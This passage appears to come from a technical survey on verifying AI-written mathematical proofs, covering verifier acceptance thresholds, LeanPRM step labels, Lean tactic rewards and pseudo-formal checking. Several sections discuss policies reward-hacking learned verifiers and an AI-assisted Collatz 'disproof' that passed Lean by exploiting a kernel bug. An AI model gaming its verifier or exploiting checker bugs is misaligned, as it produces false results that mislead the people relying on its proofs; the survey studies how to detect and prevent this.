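During this search, accepting a flawed proof does more harm than rejecting a sound one. An accepted proof stops the search for that problem, while a rejected one stays in the pool and can still become the final submission. The team could therefore use a very strict rule. In a test on 300 proofs, it accepted 1.1% of flawed proofs and rejected 81.3% of correct ones. Accepting proofs that failed up to two of the 16 checks raised false acceptances to 17.0% and lowered false rejections to 59.4%. As a training reward, the strict rule would withhold credit from about four in five of the correct proofs in this test, although the team had chosen the set to include many difficult cases.

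### When writer and verifier come from the same family

DeepSeek's writer starts from its verifier's parameters, and the Nemotron writers and checkers all derive from one model, so a misconception in the starting model can lead the writer to make an error and the verifier to accept it. Further training can reduce these shared errors. In the Nemotron test, the version trained by imitation accepted eight flawed proofs when used alone, and the version trained by reinforcement learning rejected six of them. The original model rejected only two of the eight, although it rejected 68% of flawed proofs overall.

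The remaining two flawed proofs passed all 24 checks by the three versions. One had only a minor formal defect. The other relied on the assumption that permuting the columns of an arrangement doesn't change the problem, and an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. No voting rule could have rejected this proof, because every check had passed it. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 0 out of 7, so judges from other model families helped in this case.

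They didn't help on the two IMO problems where the system got one point each. After the contest, Moshkov and colleagues had the same jury grade the proofs. Both the jury and the system's own verifier put the total at about 32 points instead of 30, and the whole difference came from those two problems. The team suspects a blind spot common to language models. The evidence is only two points on two problems, and the system's verifier had never fully accepted either proof. But if the suspicion is right, the 1.1% false-acceptance rate understates the true rate, because the jury supplied the correct labels for that test and any proof whose errors it missed was counted as valid.

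None of these papers reports a writer collapsing into obvious nonsense, as happened in the Berkeley runs. During Nemotron's reinforcement learning, the grades GPT-5.5 gave its proofs on separate problems rose along with the training reward. If the writer had been exploiting only its own verifier, those grades should have stalled or fallen. This test can't detect proof flaws that GPT-5.5 also misses.

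An experienced evaluator on Qu and colleagues' team checked a sample of QED-Nano's proofs for reward hacking and found no clear evidence of it against Gemini 3 Pro, the judge used for the benchmarks. This doesn't settle whether QED-Nano had learned to exploit gpt-oss-20b, the judge used in its training.

The evaluator found that Gemini 3 Pro was sometimes too generous. It gave 7 out of 7 to a long algebraic proof of a 2025 IMO geometry problem when the proof deserved 0. The proof used D first for a point and then for the quantity γ² + Δ², and later treated D² as equal to that quantity. It also skipped major calculations, calling one straightforward though lengthy. The evaluator didn't consider the proof deliberate exploitation, since other models had tried similar approaches to the problem.

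Another proof relied on the inverse hyperbolic tangent being convex between −1 and 1. A convex function's second derivative is never negative, but this function's is 2x/(1 − x²)², which is negative when x is below zero. The proof had mislabelled the first derivative, 1/(1 − x²), which is always positive on that interval, as the second. QED-Nano, which was checking its own proofs in that set-up, missed the error. This surprised the evaluator because the function is so well known.

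## Step labels from a proof assistant: LeanPRM

Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks proofs in its own formal language, would have rejected QED-Nano's mistake about the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Lean accepts a claim only if it follows from the axioms by permitted steps, so a confident tone or a familiar-looking argument makes no difference. But Lean can't check ordinary prose, which is how nearly all the solutions discussed so far are written.

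### What Lean checks

A Lean proof starts from a formal statement and works through it with commands called tactics. One line of a proof might read:

`have h1 : (t - 1) ^ 2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (t - 1)`

This line proves that (t − 1)² is at least zero, using a library theorem that squares are never negative. Lean expands each tactic into basic logical terms, which a small program called the kernel then checks.

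If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches the original problem. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this when translating a problem can end up with a valid proof of a different theorem.

The largest recent example is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude's help and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. He says it is far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

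A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after confirming four things:

- The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- The code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
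- Several proof checkers, including Lean's own kernel, accept the proof.

Only the first item depended on people judging the mathematics, and they had to read a short statement instead of 17 million lines. Making the formal statement match the intended problem can be harder. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a sharply critical blog post, argues that OpenAI's Lean-coded result on Yang–Mills theory proves a weak form of existence that the official prize problem explicitly excludes.

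The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, passed Lean's kernel by exploiting one. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains that it also passed an outdated version of a second checker, which had a different bug. A policy trained to satisfy Lean could learn to exploit such a bug, just as it can exploit a learned scorer. But developers can fix a kernel bug and recheck every earlier proof, which is a clearer remedy than retraining a scorer. De Moura reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which has a formal proof that it is consistent.

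### From Lean errors to step labels

LeanPRM, a framework by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, uses Lean to label steps written in prose. It starts from about 17,800 theorem statements already written in Lean, so nobody has to translate the problems. For each statement, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5 in most cases) writes a complete proof in one go. Every step is a sentence of ordinary mathematics paired with the Lean code that carries it out.

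The model never sees Lean's response. If it did, it would repair its mistakes or give up, and the errors the team wants to label would disappear. The prompt always asks for a proof and never for a mistake, so the errors arise naturally, unlike those GPT-4o inserted for PRMBench.

Lean then checks the code. Because each sentence has its own code, a failure points to one sentence. A second model call reads the proof and Lean's error messages, and handles the result in one of four ways:

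- If Lean accepted the code and the prose describes the same mathematics, every step gets the label "correct".
- If the mathematics is false, unjustified or incomplete, the first failing step and all later ones get the label "incorrect".
- If only the syntax is wrong, the model may try once to repair the code without changing the mathematics. The proof stays in the data only if Lean then accepts it.
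- If the statement is ill-posed, or the prose and the code disagree, the proof is dropped.

Separating mathematical errors from coding errors is the hard part. One proof in the pool shows that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. It uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but the code cites the library's version in a form Lean didn't accept. The second model classified this as a misapplied theorem, although the proof as written in prose is correct.

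To see how common this was, the team had Claude Opus 5 judge a sample of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The team then checked 30 flagged steps from each of several error classes. In the four classes that describe problems with the code, the judge considered 77% to 93% of the flagged steps sound, so the team removed every proof whose first failure fell into one of those classes.

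The final corpus has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 step labels. Of these proofs, 6,370 are correct and 4,264 contain an error. Unlike PRM800K, it needed no human labels.

### How reliable are the "incorrect" labels?

The judge also checked the two largest classes of mathematical error, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds. In each, it rated 13 of the 30 flagged steps as sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these steps are correct, but their code failed for formal reasons and the second model misclassified them.

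These two classes account for about half of the incorrect proofs that remain. If the same rate holds across both, roughly a fifth of all the proofs labelled incorrect have a sound step marked as their first error. Every later step then gets the wrong label too, unless the proof has a real error further on. The estimate is uncertain because the samples are small and the judge comes from the same model family as the proofs, so it may miss some real errors.

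The "correct" labels look much more reliable than the "incorrect" ones, so training on this corpus should bias a verifier toward rejecting correct steps. Labels based on final answers often have the opposite fault, with incorrect steps labeled as correct.

One proof in the paper shows how a doubtful label can arise. The theorem is that any 1,985 distinct natural numbers with no prime factor above 25 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. Each of the nine primes below 26 divides a given number either an odd or an even number of times, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. So among any 513 of the numbers, two share a pattern, and their product is a perfect square.

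Step 5 sets such a pair aside and repeats the argument with the remaining numbers, concluding that n numbers yield at least (n − 512)/2 pairs. Lean rejected the code for this step, and the paper says the written argument doesn't justify the count. But the written argument seems sound, because each round removes two numbers and produces one pair.

The gap seems to be in step 6, which treats the square roots of the pairs' products as all different, even though 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both equal 6². In step 5, the code apparently already counts roots, while the prose describes counting pairs. Step 6 was the first step that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged, and the benchmark marked both wrong.

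The wording of a proof can also reveal an error. The team removed flawed proofs whose failing step contained phrases, such as "does not follow", that pointed out the error. But in one proof in the corpus, the task is to find a number above an arbitrary bound N, and the text offers 1 with a comment that this is the weak point of the construction. A verifier could learn to look for such comments instead of checking the mathematics.

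A proof's source could have been another shortcut for predicting whether it was correct. NuminaMath-LEAN, one of the two main collections of statements, supplied 93% of the incorrect proofs, while the other, Lean-Workbook, supplied 75% of the correct ones. During training, the team repeated the rarer kind of proof within each source until correct and incorrect proofs were equally common, so each incorrect Lean-Workbook proof appeared about 17 times.

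### A reward for labelling every step

The team used the corpus to train generative verifiers based on Qwen3. A verifier reads only the prose, labels every step and gives an overall verdict. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that it labels correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof with an error, the reward is

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V,

where V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a sound proof, the product R_c × R_i gives way to a single test, which is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 if it doesn't.

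In the paper's example, the last two steps of a six-step proof are wrong. A verifier that flags only step 6 has R_c = 1, R_i = 1/2 and a correct verdict, so it earns 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The table compares this with other responses to the same proof.

| Steps flagged | R_c | R_i | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 6 only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
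| All six | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

Multiplying the two rates keeps a verifier from scoring well by giving every step the same label, unless the proof goes wrong at its first step, where flagging every step is correct. Flagging every step still scores 0.30 here because the verdict is right, but it scores zero on a sound proof.

### Lean labels against human labels

The main experiment compares verifiers with 4 billion parameters, all trained with the same recipe for 500 updates. One was trained on LeanPRM and another on PRM800K. A third was trained to solve problems, with a reward for the right final answer, to test whether this also teaches a model to check solutions.

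| Training | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Solving problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |

LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 held-out proofs, and a verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. IMO-GradingBench contains about 1,000 human-graded proofs of 30 olympiad-level problems, and the score is balanced accuracy at separating fully correct proofs from the rest.

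Training on LeanPRM did better than training on PRM800K on four of the five tests. The 14-point lead on LeanPRM-Bench is the least informative, because the test proofs come from the same pipeline and the same Claude models as the training proofs. A verifier trained on LeanPRM has also learned the pipeline's conventions. For example, when an argument stops before reaching its conclusion, the pipeline labels the last step incorrect even if it only defines a symbol.

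The leads on Hard2Verify (9.7 points), IMO-GradingBench (9.4) and PRMBench (4.1) are better evidence. But the commercial models tested earlier on Hard2Verify scored 80.7 to 85.4 on IMO-GradingBench, well above the small verifier's 66.4.

The untrained model scores 37.1 on Hard2Verify, below the 50 expected from random guessing, because an answer that the scoring program can't parse counts as wrong. Some of the improvement from training may therefore come from learning the answer format. This probably matters less for the comparison between LeanPRM and PRM800K, since both verifiers were trained on the same format.

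Learning to solve problems didn't help with checking. The third model improved from 30.0% to 47.5% accuracy on its own validation problems but did slightly worse than the untrained model on all four outside benchmarks.

A larger verifier didn't do much better either. After LeanPRM training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.0 on LeanPRM-Bench, almost the same as the 4-billion-parameter model, and only 66.7 on Hard2Verify. Part of the drop on Hard2Verify comes from format errors, which made 9% of its answers there unreadable.

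On ProcessBench, LeanPRM training barely improved on the untrained model and scored 8.1 points lower than PRM800K training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that ProcessBench's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K, but they attribute most of the gap to how differently the two datasets treat missing justifications. In a longer training run, the number of times their verifier flagged a step before the true first error rose from 158 to 236 to 379. This fits their explanation, but the training data also changed between the first two measurements.

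Sound steps mislabelled as errors would produce the same pattern, because they also train a verifier to flag steps early. Someone could test the two explanations by reading the early flags. If most fall on true but poorly justified steps, the difference in conventions is responsible. If most fall on steps that a strict grader would accept, the training labels are probably at fault.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from Lean. LeanPRM consists of proofs, while PRM800K consists mainly of solutions with a final answer, so a verifier might do better on Hard2Verify simply because it was trained on more proofs. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have a language model label the same proofs without Lean and train a verifier on those labels, but they say they haven't done this.

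### Choosing among proofs

To test selection, the team drew N of the graded proofs for each IMO-GradingBench problem and picked one at random from those the verifier accepted, which is the rule in the theorem behind PRISM. With N = 16, the chosen proof was correct 35.9% of the time with the LeanPRM verifier, 33.2% with the PRM800K verifier, and 32.4% when chosen at random from all the proofs drawn. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of the proofs although only 30% were correct, so choosing from those it accepted was nearly the same as choosing from all of them.

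A gain of 3.5 points is about one more problem out of 30. The gain can be this small despite the verifier's balanced accuracy of 66% because that accuracy pools proofs from all the problems. A verifier can score well by recognising that most proofs of a hard problem fail, which doesn't help it choose between two proofs of the same problem.

### Rewarding a prover for each step Lean accepts

If the policy writes its proofs directly in Lean, there is no prose that the labels could fail to match. Kim and Yun (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter provers this way in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, using Lean's response to each tactic as a step reward.

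If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic gets a reward of 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones get −0.10. The program then subtracts the share of proofs in the group that succeeded from each reward. It adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole proof, but only at the first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic.

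If two of eight proofs succeed, the share of successes is 0.25. Tactics in the successful proofs then get a step advantage of 0.75, while those in the failed proofs get −0.30 before the first error and −0.35 from that error on. If all eight fail, the two values are −0.05 and −0.10, whereas a reward for complete proofs alone would give no signal. Training still discourages the sound tactics in a failed proof, but less strongly than the tactics from the first error on.

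The table shows the share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains olympiad-style problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

| Prover and test | Before training | Whole-proof reward | Tactic reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.8% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
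| DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

The combined reward did at least as well as either reward alone in all four cases, but the gains were small. Lean checks that a tactic is valid, but not that it brings the proof closer to completion, which may be why the tactic reward did little by itself. Proofs didn't get longer during training, so the provers don't seem to have padded them with easy valid tactics.

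It is also unclear how much the exact location of the error matters. When Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, STP-Lean solved 58.7% of MiniF2F with 64 attempts, only half a point less than with separate penalties. With 32 attempts, it did slightly better with the same penalty for every tactic, 57.7% against 57.1%. On ProofNet, separate penalties helped by about a point with either number of attempts.

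### Formal structure without a formal language

Much of the mathematics that researchers use isn't in Lean's libraries yet, and translating a research proof into Lean can take months or years. On Hard2Verify, Barkallah and colleagues used self-contained modules that keep the structure of a formal proof but leave the content in prose. Their pseudo-formal format also records which modules use the conclusions of others, and these links must not form a loop, which rules out circular arguments.

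After rewriting a proof as modules, the language model compares the result with the original. When it checks a module, it assumes the conclusions the module relies on are true. A final calibration step identifies the serious objections and links them to the original text.

Each check needs only a short piece of text. If every part of a module has length at most L, and a module inherits assumptions through at most D levels, the text for one check is no longer than a constant times L(L + D + 1). This bound doesn't depend on the number of modules, so a proof with more modules needs more checks, but the limit on the text for each check stays the same.

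One example comes from a solution to a 2024 IMO problem. An early result shows that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, but S could contain 1 and −2. The two claims are far apart in the original solution. The verifier caught the error in the rewritten version, which places the earlier result next to the lemma that misuses it.

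On Hard2Verify, the method wrongly flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof than checking the original text directly, after eight runs. Splitting the work into small checks doesn't explain the benefit by itself. When the model checked each original step separately with the full solution in view, it needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as a single call on the whole solution. Without the calibration step, the method did worse than checking the original text directly.

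Barkallah and colleagues also tested the pseudo-formal method on research mathematics. From 100 papers, they collected 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. The method found more of these than direct checking, but both missed roughly 40% after eight runs. In a second test, expert referees had identified 24 errors in 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. A single run of the pseudo-formal method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of these errors, compared with 54% for direct checking, a difference of about three errors. The share of false alarms was almost the same.

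A language model performs every check, so unlike Lean, the method can't guarantee that a proof is correct. The rewriting can also hide an error if the model fills a gap while restating an argument. The prompt forbids such repairs, and a separate call compares each module with the original, but that call also relies on a language model to notice changes.
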